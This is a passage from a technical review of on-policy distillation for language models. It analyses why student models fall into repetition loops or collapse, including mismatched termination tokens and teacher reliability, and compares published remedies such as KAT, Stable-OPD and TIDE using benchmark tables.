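But the artificial penalty may have been milder than the real one. In batches scored by a different teacher, JustRL-1.5B, the student's termination token had an advantage of about −22.5, meaning the teacher gave it roughly six billion times less probability than the student did.

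Using the same batches, the team estimated how strongly each of 200 positions affected the student's predictions at the other positions. The termination token accounted for 3% of the total influence at step 10, wasn't among the top ten positions at step 50, and accounted for 32% at step 100. Because its influence varied this much and the team had deliberately included it in the sample, the evidence that this token disrupts the rest of the student's writing is much weaker than the evidence that penalizing it stops the student from finishing.

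### Masking special tokens in another pair

Fu and colleagues masked mismatched tokens in a student-teacher pair that had not collapsed. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the teacher was OpenThinker3-7B. They were concerned about termination tokens and also about tags, such as the one that opens a stretch of reasoning. Two models can split the same tag into different tokens, and the teacher then gives the first token of the student's tag a low probability even though the text is identical.

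Plain sampled-token OPD raised the student's average on five math benchmarks from 28.2 to 36.4, and masking the problematic tokens raised it to 40.7. Most of the extra gain came from AIME'24, where the score rose from 10.0 to 26.7, which is five more problems out of 30, apparently with one attempt at each. Masking raised the average on the other four benchmarks by 1.2 points.

A second experiment alternated math with household tasks in a text-based game. Masking raised the math average from 34.8 to 36.6 and the success rate in the game from 90.6% to 93.8%. Both experiments were also run with a different loss, which compares the models over the teacher's 32 most probable tokens. With this loss, masking made almost no difference in the first experiment (41.7 without it and 41.5 with it) and lowered the math average in the second from 41.7 to 38.6.

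Masking probably helps sampled-token OPD somewhat, but these results are too noisy to estimate how much. The unmasked student still improved by eight points, so a mismatch in special tokens doesn't always cause a collapse.

### Collapses with and without a mismatch

Yu and colleagues trained the same pair of models as Zhang, Liao and colleagues and describe no alignment or masking of termination tokens, so the collapse they saw may well have had the same cause. One of their examples, in which the student found the right answer and then invented 149 more subproblems, fits this explanation. Two others fit less well, because the student wrote junk from the first few tokens and never reached a natural place to stop. The student also looped in some rollouts before any distillation.

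In other runs, mismatched endings can't be the whole explanation. Gu and colleagues trained GPT-2 students that used the same vocabulary as their teacher, and the students still repeated phrases. When Wang, Wang and colleagues used one Qwen3 model to teach a smaller one, answers grew to the length limit, although the two models presumably end answers in the same way. In *SimpleOPD*, leaving termination tokens out of the loss only partly solved the problem. The runs by Luo and colleagues are harder to classify because their students had first trained on written solutions, which may have taught them the teacher's ending.

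Li and colleagues report the clearest case of collapse without a mismatch between teacher and student. Their teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the student R1-Distill-1.5B after further RL, so the two models should use the same tokens and behave similarly in most respects. They trained the student with six limits on response length. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best, while 500 and 1,000 provided too little signal per rollout. At 10,000 and 15,000, training collapsed late in the run. The overlap between the two models' most probable tokens dropped sharply, and the student's entropy spiked.

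With the 15,000-token limit, the student's entropy rose first at the end of its responses, where the teacher was least likely to be reliable. The high entropy spread toward the beginning over later training steps, and the teacher's entropy followed a similar pattern. Entropy falls inside repetitive loops, so the student was probably becoming incoherent rather than repetitive.

A continuation test supports this reading. Li and colleagues took student rollouts longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them at several points and had the teacher continue from each cut. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Harder problems at the later cuts can't explain the decline, because every cut used the same rollouts. However, rollouts that long probably include many that had already gone wrong.

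The prompt format also matters, even for this closely related pair. One template asked the student to end with a line that begins "Answer:", and the other asked for the answer in a box, as in the teacher's RL training. With the same math problems, switching to the teacher's template improved accuracy on all three benchmarks. Unlike a mismatched termination token, the less familiar template reduced the benefit of OPD without causing a collapse.

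### Where the useful signal is

If the student and teacher mostly agree on worthless text, training on the positions where they agree should teach the student little. Yu and colleagues tested this by sorting the tokens in each batch by the size of their advantage. They trained one run only on the 60% of tokens with the smallest advantages in absolute value, and another only on the 20% where the student most overestimated its token's probability relative to the teacher.

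| Positions used to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.87% | 21.12% | 13,465 |
| All | 6.87% | 25.29% | 22,395 |
| Best-matched 60% | 7.18% | 20.92% | 12,702 |
| Most mismatched 20% | 14.58% | 28.16% | 29,655 |

The student clearly learned more from the most mismatched positions than from the best-matched ones, and training on the most mismatched positions alone worked better than training on all positions. But positions where the models agree can also be informative. With R1-Distill-1.5B as the student and JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, training on the best-matched 60% of positions raised accuracy from 37.1% to 42.2%, about 60% of the gain from ordinary OPD.

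The answer lengths in the table are more informative about the cause of the loops than the accuracies are. Tokens that continue an established loop have advantages close to zero, so the run on mismatched positions should have left out nearly all of them. Yet its answers came close to the limit of 31,744 tokens. The run on matched positions should have included most of the loop tokens, but its answers became slightly shorter. Positive advantages on repeated tokens therefore can't be the main reason this student's answers grew.

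The growth must have come mostly from tokens with large negative advantages. These include the student's termination token and tokens that would have ended a loop, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The matched run also provides weaker evidence than the run it is compared with, because it barely changed the student in any way.

Li and colleagues trained only on tokens that were among the 16 most probable for both models and obtained nearly the full benefit of OPD, which seems to conflict with this result. Training on tokens in only one model's top 16 worked much less well. However, Li and colleagues selected tokens within each position, whereas Yu and colleagues selected whole positions. Two models can have the same leading candidates but give them very different probabilities. Li and colleagues also used the closely related pair, in which the student rarely lacks a token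 that is likely under the teacher.

In the pair with the larger gap, the teacher's most probable token was outside the student's top 16 at 1.3% of the positions outside loops. The student's median probability for such a token was about 0.0002, and Yu and colleagues calculate that the student would need about 4,900 attempts to sample it. The teacher's termination token is an extreme example of such a token. The teacher's probabilities can contain a valuable correction at these positions, but an update that depends on the student's probability hardly uses it.

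### Improvement without a teacher

In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked whether the teacher's signal causes the gains at all. Their student was Qwen3-1.7B with its long reasoning mode switched off, and their teachers were Qwen3 models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters. They first collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each of 500 math problems and examined the advantage on the final answer. They called the signal noisy if a correct answer had a negative advantage or a wrong answer had a positive one.

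By this measure, 30.6% of the smallest teacher's signals were noisy, compared with 34.7% for the middle teacher and 50.6% for the largest. The largest teacher gave a negative advantage to 97.8% of the correct answers and 96.6% of the wrong ones, so its signal on these tokens was almost unrelated to correctness.

They then trained one student on all rollouts, another on only those with a noisy signal, and a third on only the rest. All three improved to about the same level. The teacher's guidance may still matter, because the rollouts were filtered using only the final answer. A wrong answer often follows predictably from an earlier mistake, and the teacher may have penalized that mistake correctly. The noisy rollouts still contained all of those earlier signals.

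Ding and Zhang found that training only on the student's highest-probability tokens had no noticeable effect, even when they replaced the advantages with random numbers between −1 and 1. Training on the 20% of tokens with the lowest probability worked as well as training on all of them. They then removed the teacher and gave each of those low-probability tokens a fixed advantage of −0.5. The student improved about as much as it had with OPD, and its answers grew to a similar length, about 12,000 tokens. With a fixed advantage of +0.2, training collapsed within 40 steps, and the student produced very short, garbled answers.

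In this setup, most of the benefit came from making the student's unlikely tokens even less likely. A version with larger penalties where the student's predictions were less certain reached 48.9% on AIME'24, compared with 32.1% for OPD and 13.4% before training.

The choice of student probably explains much of this. Qwen3-1.7B already scored 46.6% on AIME'24 with its reasoning mode switched on, so training mostly had to restore an ability the student already had. Models that started with higher scores gained less. The reasoning version of Olmo3-7B, for example, went from 71.9% to 77.3%. A base model that had never learned to reason at length might need much more from its teacher.

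A fixed penalty on unlikely tokens would also apply to tokens that leave a loop, yet answers in the run with −0.5 settled at a stable length while accuracy rose. Penalizing those tokens is therefore not enough to cause a collapse in a student that can still end its answers and presumably seldom loops. Growth in length alone does not show that a teacher is misleading the student, since length also grew without a teacher.

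### Why compatibility matters more than the teacher's score

Li and colleagues found that the choice of teacher matters a great deal in OPD, and that a teacher's benchmark score is a poor guide to choosing one. This suggests that OPD does more than suppress unlikely tokens, because the choice of teacher would hardly matter if that were all it did.

In one comparison, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned from each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers with similar scores: the ordinary Qwen3-4B chat model and Qwen3-4B-Base after GRPO. The second teacher was more like the student because both came from base models. The student learned more from this teacher, and their most probable tokens overlapped more from the start. The overlap later became similar for both teachers, but the student trained with the second remained more accurate.

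Li and colleagues attribute this to compatible ways of reasoning. The termination token may also explain part of it. The second teacher probably kept its base model's termination token, which the student shares, while the chat model uses a different one. Overlap is averaged over all positions, so one token per answer can't explain the difference in overlap, but it could explain some of the difference in accuracy. The same doubt applies to their finding that OPD works better after the student has trained on 200,000 of the teacher's answers, because that training would also have taught the student the teacher's termination token.

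Other comparisons avoid this problem. Each uses two versions of a teacher with a common origin, so their endings presumably match. R1-Distill-1.5B learned more from a related 7-billion-parameter model with extra RL than from the version without it, and Qwen3-1.7B showed the same pattern with two versions of Qwen3-4B. The team concludes that a teacher also needs to know something the student hasn't already learned from similar training data.

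In a reverse test, JustRL-1.5B learned from its own earlier version, R1-Distill-1.5B. It lost its gains from RL, declining almost identically to when its teacher was the slightly stronger R1-Distill-7B. A general benefit from suppressing unlikely tokens couldn't have produced this result. The students were learning to write like their teachers, whether or not that improved their performance.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues measured compatibility as the probability that the student gives to the teacher's top tokens, the smallest set that holds 90% of the teacher's probability. They compared two students of JustRL-1.5B on a fixed set of texts written by a teacher. R1-Distill-1.5B gave those tokens high probability from the start and generally moved closer to the teacher. Qwen3-1.7B-Base started with a much lower probability, and training moved it further from the teacher where it was confident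 and the two differed strongly.

These measurements used teacher-written text, so strange student text can't have distorted the teacher's probabilities during the test. Strange text during training may still have contributed to the change, but the result fits the simpler explanation that a student can't learn tokens it almost never writes.

### How both explanations can be true

The termination-token controls show that the teacher's signal pushed one student toward the collapse. The push came at the end of finished solutions, which are ordinary text for the teacher, Qwen3-8B. The teacher's probabilities were accurate there, because it would not end an answer with the student's token. Invalid teacher probabilities on unfamiliar text therefore did not start this collapse.

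The text became unfamiliar to the teacher later, once the student had started to repeat itself. The teacher then mostly continued the loop too, so its probabilities did little to help the student get out. A mismatch can explain how a student gets into loops, and an unreliable teacher can explain why it stays in them. The first step could also have a cause other than a mismatch, such as a length limit that cuts off many answers or a student that already loops.

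Aligning the tokens removes one cause of loops without changing how the teacher responds to them. In the two control runs, the student wrote fewer endless answers, but the teacher's signal on any remaining loops was presumably as poor as before. Training can therefore become stable even though the teacher is no better at correcting loops.

The mismatch explanation has the stronger evidence because it was tested by direct intervention, but only on one pair of models. The evidence against the teacher covers more pairs, and the late collapse with JustRL-1.5B shows that matching termination tokens don't guarantee stability. No experiment has yet separated the teacher's effect inside loops from everything else. Doing so would require a student that already loops, a teacher with the same termination token, and two runs that differ only in whether the loss includes the tokens inside loops. If loops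 became longer only when the loss included those tokens, the teacher's signal would be driving the repetition. If loops stayed equally long in both runs, the signal would merely be failing to correct it.

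## What the remedies show about the signal

Each published fix for on-policy distillation (OPD) changes some part of training, such as which tokens count or how the loss uses the teacher's probabilities. Comparing runs with and without the fix gives some evidence about where the teacher's signal fails. This evidence is seldom clear, because most fixes change several things at once, and a fix can work for reasons its designers didn't anticipate.

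The table gives average benchmark accuracy in percent. The benchmarks differ between methods, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Change to training | Student | Plain OPD | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop rollouts when KL stays low (Xin and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 19.0 | 20.1 |
| | Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.6 | 42.0 |
| Add reference solutions and a KL limit (Luo and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 36.1 |
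| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Compare the teacher's top 32 tokens (Fu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| Limit penalties and teach missing tokens (Yu and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 20.3 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.7 | 46.7 |
| Use forward KL where the student lacks the teacher's tokens (Zhang, Liao and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| | Qwen3-4B-Base | 25.0 | 27.5 |
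| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 28.4 | 30.1 |
| Reward tokens that make the teacher confident (Liu and colleagues) | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 31.6 | 33.2 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.8 | 48.4 |

The largest gain, more than 13 points, came in a teacher-student pair where plain OPD had left the student's accuracy unchanged. The same method added only one point in a pair where plain OPD already worked. All the students are Qwen models or derive from them, and most of the benchmarks are math competitions. Gains of a point or two could also be due to chance, since solving one more problem in every attempt at one year's AIME raises a student's score by 3.3 points.

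### Leaving out late text

Xin and colleagues based a stopping rule, KAT (KL Agreement Trap Termination), on their diagnosis of low-KL stretches. The teacher scores each rollout as the student writes it. Once the program detects a low-KL stretch, it ends the rollout and discards everything from the start of that stretch. The rule takes effect after 50 training steps and exempts the first few tokens of every answer.

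Averaged over the two students, KAT raised accuracy from 30.27% to 31.08%, a gain of 0.8 points, and cut the average rollout from 1,480 tokens to 596. The team also tried two cruder ways of shortening rollouts:

| Training rollouts | 1.7B accuracy | 1.7B length | 4B accuracy | 4B length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 18.98 | 1,013 | 41.56 | 1,947 |
| Cut at a random point | 19.73 | 682 | 40.62 | 863 |
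| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 19.02 | 730 | 41.13 | 987 |
| Cut by KAT | 20.14 | 456 | 42.01 | 736 |

For the smaller student, random cuts produced about two-thirds of KAT's gain, so most of the benefit there may not come from detecting agreement. The larger student's results are better evidence for the rule, since random cuts lowered its score by 0.9 points while KAT raised it by 0.5. The clearest result is that KAT cut both the text and the training time by more than half without losing accuracy, so the students can't have learned much from the discarded text.

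That doesn't show that the text did harm. Plain OPD raised the smaller student's score from 9.4% to 19.0% and the larger one's from 12.1% to 41.6%. Neither run collapsed, so the scores don't show whether KAT would prevent a collapse.

The team also tested directly whether the discarded text does harm, by adding parts of it back into training and measuring accuracy on MATH-500. Adding the low-KL stretches lowered accuracy, and adding the text after them lowered it more. This makes sense if large disagreements late in a rollout cause most of the harm. Within a low-KL stretch, most advantages are close to zero, so the updates are small. After it, the KL can rise again, which makes the updates larger at prefixes where the student may already have gone wrong.

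Text with low KL can still be useful. When the team capped all rollouts at 256 tokens, adding KAT slightly lowered accuracy because it removed useful early text. The rule seems to work because low KL more often indicates worthless text late in a rollout than near the start.

Cutting could also help for a simpler reason, which is that both students are base models and end an answer with a different token from their teacher, Qwen3-8B. Any cut before the end of an answer removes the student's termination token, and the huge penalty on it, from the update. Random cuts would do this too, but they helped only the smaller student. Repeating the comparison with aligned termination tokens would show how much of the gain remains.

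Results from Liu and colleagues give a rough measure of how much late text hurts training in a different teacher-student pair. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by plain OPD with four limits on rollout length. Averaged over three years of AIME, the student scored 36.4% with a limit of 3,000 tokens, 37.2% with 9,000, 37.4% with 16,000 and 35.1% with 39,000. The score at the longest limit was therefore about two points below the scores at 9,000 and 16,000. Li and colleagues trained the same student with a different teacher, and their runs collapsed with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, so the signal does not stop being useful at the same length in every setup.

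A cut based on KL or length also treats right and wrong answers alike. In the continuation tests by Wang, Luo and colleagues, the teacher's accuracy fell with length only on rollouts that ended in a wrong answer. A rule that shortened only those rollouts would keep the later parts of correct solutions, where the teacher remained reliable. Unlike KAT, such a rule requires developers to be able to check answers.

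### Keeping the training text close to the teacher's

Luo and colleagues took the opposite approach and added good text. Their method, Stable-OPD, trains the student on four of its own rollouts for each problem and on one reference solution written by DeepSeek-R1. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

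where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual supervised loss on the reference solution and $\pi_0$ is a frozen reference model, such as the student before OPD. The last term limits how far the student can drift from that model. The weights $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two additions.

The gains over plain OPD were 7.2 points for the smaller student and 3.8 for the larger. With OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher, the smaller student's repetition rate stayed near zero throughout. With R1-Distill-7B, repetition and the share of rollouts that hit the length limit rose slowly near the end of training, though much less than under plain OPD. The method may only have delayed the problem in that pair.

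Stable-OPD used the same 46,000 solutions as training on solutions alone, but scored 4.2 points higher with the smaller model and 3.5 points higher with the larger. The two methods may differ in other ways, such as the number of updates. Still, the comparison suggests that the teacher's signal was useful even for teacher-student pairs where plain OPD collapsed, as long as something else kept the rollouts stable.

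Most of this improvement probably came from the reference solutions. In a separate test with R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, plain OPD scored 28.0%, adding the KL limit raised this to 29.7%, and then adding reference solutions raised it to 35.7%. The team didn't test the solutions without the limit, so their separate effect is uncertain. Every reference solution ends properly, so each batch contains some finished answers however badly the student's own rollouts go.

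The KL limit does little to stop a loop once it has begun, because the frozen reference model also gives continued repetition a high probability. If the reference gives the next repeated token a probability of 0.99 and training raises the student's to 0.999, the student's loops become ten times as long on average, but the KL between the two models is only about 0.007 nats per token. The limit can do more where a loop starts, or at the end of an answer, if the frozen model's predictions are sensible there.

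Supervised training before OPD has a similar purpose, but it doesn't guarantee stability. The students in these experiments had first trained on 33,000 solutions, and plain OPD still collapsed. Zhang, Liao and colleagues first trained their students on 400,000 answers, and plain OPD then raised scores by 0.8 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter student, 3.8 for a 4-billion one and 5.1 for an 8-billion one.

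Even a student that starts close to its teacher can get worse during distillation. Liu and colleagues distilled Qwen3-32B into the fully trained Qwen3-1.7B, and the student's accuracy rose at first, then steadily declined. They suspect that the two models already agreed so well that small leftover differences dominated the updates, but they didn't test this.

Two other methods change the rollout. Gu and colleagues sampled it from a blend of teacher and student, which makes loops less likely to start. Jiang and colleagues had the teacher rewrite the student's rollout, so that the student no longer trains on everything that follows a failed prefix. When the teacher writes more of the text, there is less doubt that its probabilities apply, but the student gets less practice in continuing its own text, which was the reason for using OPD. If rewriting improves the student, that would show that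 failed prefixes are poor training material, but it would not make the teacher's scores on them better.

### Comparing more of the teacher's tokens

Fu and colleagues kept the student's text and changed how the loss compares the two models. Their top-K loss computes the reverse KL over the teacher's 32 most probable tokens after rescaling the probabilities. Accuracy rose from 36.4% to 41.7%. But masking special tokens alone raised plain OPD to 40.7%, and the new method also used top-p sampling, which the baseline didn't.

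A smaller test separates the loss from the sampling. It measured accuracy on AIME'24 over 32 attempts per problem:

| Loss | Ordinary sampling | Top-p sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | 20.4 | 21.6 |
| Teacher's top 32 tokens | 17.7 | 23.6 |

With ordinary sampling, using more of the teacher's probabilities made the student worse. The new loss helped only when top-p sampling kept very unlikely tokens out of the rollouts. A likely reason is that the loss compares the two models only on the teacher's top 32 tokens. It doesn't directly penalize the student for writing a token outside that set, even one to which the teacher gives almost no probability, so another part of training has to keep such tokens out of the text.

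Ignoring tokens outside the set can also be an advantage. If the teacher gives the student's termination token a negligible probability, that token falls outside the set, so training doesn't suppress it. This would explain why masking special tokens made little difference with the new loss in math training.

The rescaling also turned out to be essential. Without it, training collapsed quickly, and Liu and colleagues saw similar instability when they omitted it from a related loss. The mathematics suggests why. Each token $v$ in the set contributes $\pi(v)\ln\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)}$ to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(v)$ to zero gives

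$$\ln\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)} + 1 = 0, \qquad \pi(v) = \frac{q(v)}{e} \approx 0.37\,q(v)$$

When reverse KL is summed over only the teacher's most probable tokens, the student gets its lowest loss by giving each of them 37% of the teacher's probability and moving the rest to tokens that the loss doesn't count. This loss is negative, lower than if the student matched the teacher exactly. The truncated sum is thus easy to exploit, even though the full sum isn't. The fault lies in the loss, since this can happen even when the teacher's probabilities are perfectly accurate.

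One experiment suggests that the method does more than work around mismatched tokens. The teacher came from the same base model as the 1.5-billion-parameter student, so special tokens were unlikely to be a problem. The student's success rate at shopping on a simulated website still rose from 50.0% to 57.8%.

But the results are sensitive to small choices. Adding the student's sampled token to the teacher's 32 tokens lowered the math average from 41.7% to 26.9% in training that alternated math with household tasks, but raised it from 41.7% to 42.9% in training on math alone. Fu and colleagues treat this comparison as preliminary. The drop of about 15 points from one extra token per position is larger than the gain from any remedy in the first table, and no account of the teacher's reliability explains it.

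### Teaching tokens that the student hardly ever writes

TIDE, the method of Yu and colleagues, treats two kinds of disagreement separately. The first kind is a token that the student wrote and the teacher considers unlikely. TIDE keeps the 20% of positions where this disagreement is largest and replaces the advantage $A$ with

$$h(A) = 2\,\big(e^{A/2} - 1\big)$$

This is almost equal to $A$ when $A$ is near zero, but it never falls below −2. An advantage of −2.3 becomes −1.4, and the −22.5 recorded for one student's termination token would become −2.

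The second kind is a token that the teacher prefers and the student rarely writes. TIDE finds the 20% of positions where the student gives too little probability to the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. It then trains the student directly toward the teacher's probabilities for those tokens, so the student doesn't have to sample them first. Only positions in the two groups count toward the loss.

With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, this raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 6.9% to 20.3% and shortened its answers from 22,395 tokens to 7,294. The share of responses without a final answer fell from 65.5% to 5.4%. Testing the parts separately gave a more complicated picture:

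| Version | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain OPD | 6.87 | 22,400 |
| Largest penalties only, unlimited | 14.58 | 29,700 |
| Largest penalties only, limited by $h$ | 18.57 | 23,600 |
| Missing tokens only | 18.32 | 13,900 |
| Both parts (TIDE) | 20.34 | 7,300 |

Limiting the penalties accounted for four points of accuracy, which supports the idea that a few extreme advantages distort training. But the answers stayed as long as they were under plain OPD, and only the versions that taught missing tokens shortened them.

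When the team varied the weight of the second part, the results showed even more clearly that response length could change while accuracy barely did. At a quarter of the standard weight, accuracy was 20.09%, nearly the same as with full TIDE, but responses averaged 26,900 tokens and about 42% of them had no final answer. Even if every response without an answer ran to the limit of 31,744 tokens, the others would still have averaged about 23,000 tokens. These students therefore probably kept writing after reaching an answer in many of their responses.

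This looks more like a failure to stop generating than a failure to reason. The two models in this pair use different termination tokens, and the teacher's is the kind of token that the second part of TIDE teaches. As the weight of that part rose from 0.25 to 2, average length fell from 26,900 tokens to 5,100. In experiments by Zhang, Liao and colleagues, aligning the termination tokens had a similar effect with no other change to the loss. Yu and colleagues don't report TIDE with aligned tokens, so its success may have more to do with termination than with loops. In their other pair, where the termination tokens should match, TIDE raised the score by one point and barely changed the length.

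TIDE also assumes, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, that the teacher is reliable at each position used for training. It selects positions by how much the teacher and student disagree, without checking which is right. This keeps most tokens of an established loop out of the loss, because the two models agree there. But in muddled text, the teacher can disagree strongly with the student without providing a useful training signal, and TIDE would still select those positions.

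Zhang, Liao and colleagues also teach missing tokens directly, but they keep plain OPD at most positions. At each position, they take the smallest set of tokens that holds 90% of the teacher's probability. If the student gives that set less than 20% probability, the loss switches to forward KL over the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. It also switches if more than 30% of the set's probability under the teacher is on tokens whose teacher probability is over six times their student probability. Forward KL suits these positions because it can raise the probability of tokens the student rarely writes.

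Starting from base models, the rule gained 1.7 to 2.5 points over plain OPD in math. On programming problems it gained 2.9 to 3.4 points, nearly all from LiveCodeBench, the hardest of the three sets. The more informative comparison is with two earlier methods that apply forward KL at other positions:

| Where the loss uses forward KL | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (plain OPD) | 15.8 | 25.0 | 28.4 |
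| Where the teacher is uncertain | 15.2 | 25.4 | 27.0 |
| Where the sampled token has no positive advantage | 12.3 | 24.7 | 27.9 |
| Where the student lacks the teacher's tokens | 18.1 | 27.5 | 30.1 |

Using forward KL where the teacher is uncertain brought no consistent benefit, and the share of completed answers still collapsed in the 4-billion-parameter run. The teacher is usually certain at the end of a solution, so a rule based on its uncertainty does not apply to the termination token, but a rule based on the student's missing tokens does.

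Mismatched endings probably don't explain the whole gain. The rule still raised average scores by 1.4 to 2.1 points in students that had first trained on 400,000 written answers, which presumably taught them how to end an answer. But the averages cover only four benchmarks, three of them with 30 problems each, so solving one more AIME problem in every attempt adds 0.8 points. In the 1.7-billion-parameter student with this earlier training, the rule based on advantages did just as well.

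Applying forward KL at every position is risky. Zhang, Liao and colleagues found that it worked no better than applying forward KL selectively. When Liu and colleagues applied it throughout with a different teacher-student pair, the student's entropy rose sharply after about 50 steps and its AIME'24 accuracy fell toward zero. Where the teacher spreads probability over many tokens, matching its whole distribution can teach the student many poor continuations.

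### Steering toward text on which the teacher is confident

Liu and colleagues tried to keep the student on text where the teacher's signal is strong. Where the student is uncertain, their method takes the student's eight most probable tokens and measures how confident the teacher would be about the next token after each one. If a token leads to higher confidence than the alternatives, the method adds a bonus to that token's usual advantage.

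The bonus raised accuracy by 1.6 points for the smaller student and 2.6 for the larger. If it works by slowing the student's drift, it should help more in long rollouts, and the smaller student's results are roughly consistent with this. The bonus lowered that student's average accuracy on three years of AIME by 2.5 points with a limit of 3,000 tokens, but raised it by 1.5 points at 9,000, 1.3 at 16,000 and 4.2 at 39,000.

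Another of their tests fits this explanation poorly. They argue that the teacher's peak probability and its entropy rank the candidate tokens in the same order, so a bonus for low entropy should work about as well as one for high peak probability. But the entropy version averaged 32.5% on the same three benchmarks, versus 38.8% for the peak-probability version and 37.2% for plain OPD. Either the two measures rank tokens quite differently in practice, or the bonus helps for a reason other than keeping the text familiar.

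Another remedy credited each token with the KL of all later tokens, giving less weight to more distant ones. No setting improved on plain OPD, and some made the student's entropy collapse. This agrees with the earlier evidence that feedback from late in a rollout is too noisy to guide decisions near its start.

### What the remedies do inside a loop

All six methods keep the teacher frozen, so a remedy doesn't change the probability the teacher gives to the next repetition of a particular loop. A remedy can change only whether the loop enters the training text and how the loss uses the teacher's scores.

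The earlier worked example shows how little most of them change. Deep in a loop, the student continues with probability 0.99 and the teacher with 0.999, so plain OPD penalizes tokens that leave the loop and makes the loop longer. The six methods would treat this prefix as follows:

| Method | Likely effect in the loop |
|---|---|
| Stopping when KL stays low | The rollout ends and most of the loop drops out of training |
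| Reference solutions and a KL limit | The same push toward repetition, diluted by good text |
| Teacher's top 32 tokens | The same push, if the exit token is in the set |
| TIDE | The penalty for leaving shrinks from −2.3 to −1.4 |
| Forward KL for missing tokens | No change from plain OPD |
| Bonus for teacher confidence | No change from plain OPD |

The forward-KL rule doesn't apply because the student already gives 99% probability to the teacher's top token. TIDE's limit on penalties would slow the loop's growth by about 40% but not reverse it. The confidence bonus applies only where the student's entropy is above 0.2 nats, and here it is about 0.06. At the start of a loop, while the student's entropy is still high, the bonus could apply and might favor the repetition, because copying tends to make the teacher more confident. That would explain why students wrote repetitive text when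 Liu and colleagues made the bonus ten times as strong.

None of the six methods makes the teacher's probabilities train the student to leave a repetition loop. KAT avoids using the probabilities inside loops, and the other methods mostly leave the push toward repetition in place. Yet repetition stayed near zero in one of Luo and colleagues' pairs, and TIDE made answers much shorter. The most likely explanation is that these methods reduce the number of rollouts that enter a loop, by teaching students to finish answers or by keeping their earlier text more coherent.

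Changing the signal inside a loop would require changing the teacher. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained their teacher on unfinished student solutions in general, and it became much better at completing them. Developers could train a teacher in the same way on prefixes that end in a loop, rewarding it for leaving the loop and reaching the answer. If the teacher then gave the next repetition in the example a probability below 0.99, plain OPD would begin to shorten the loop.
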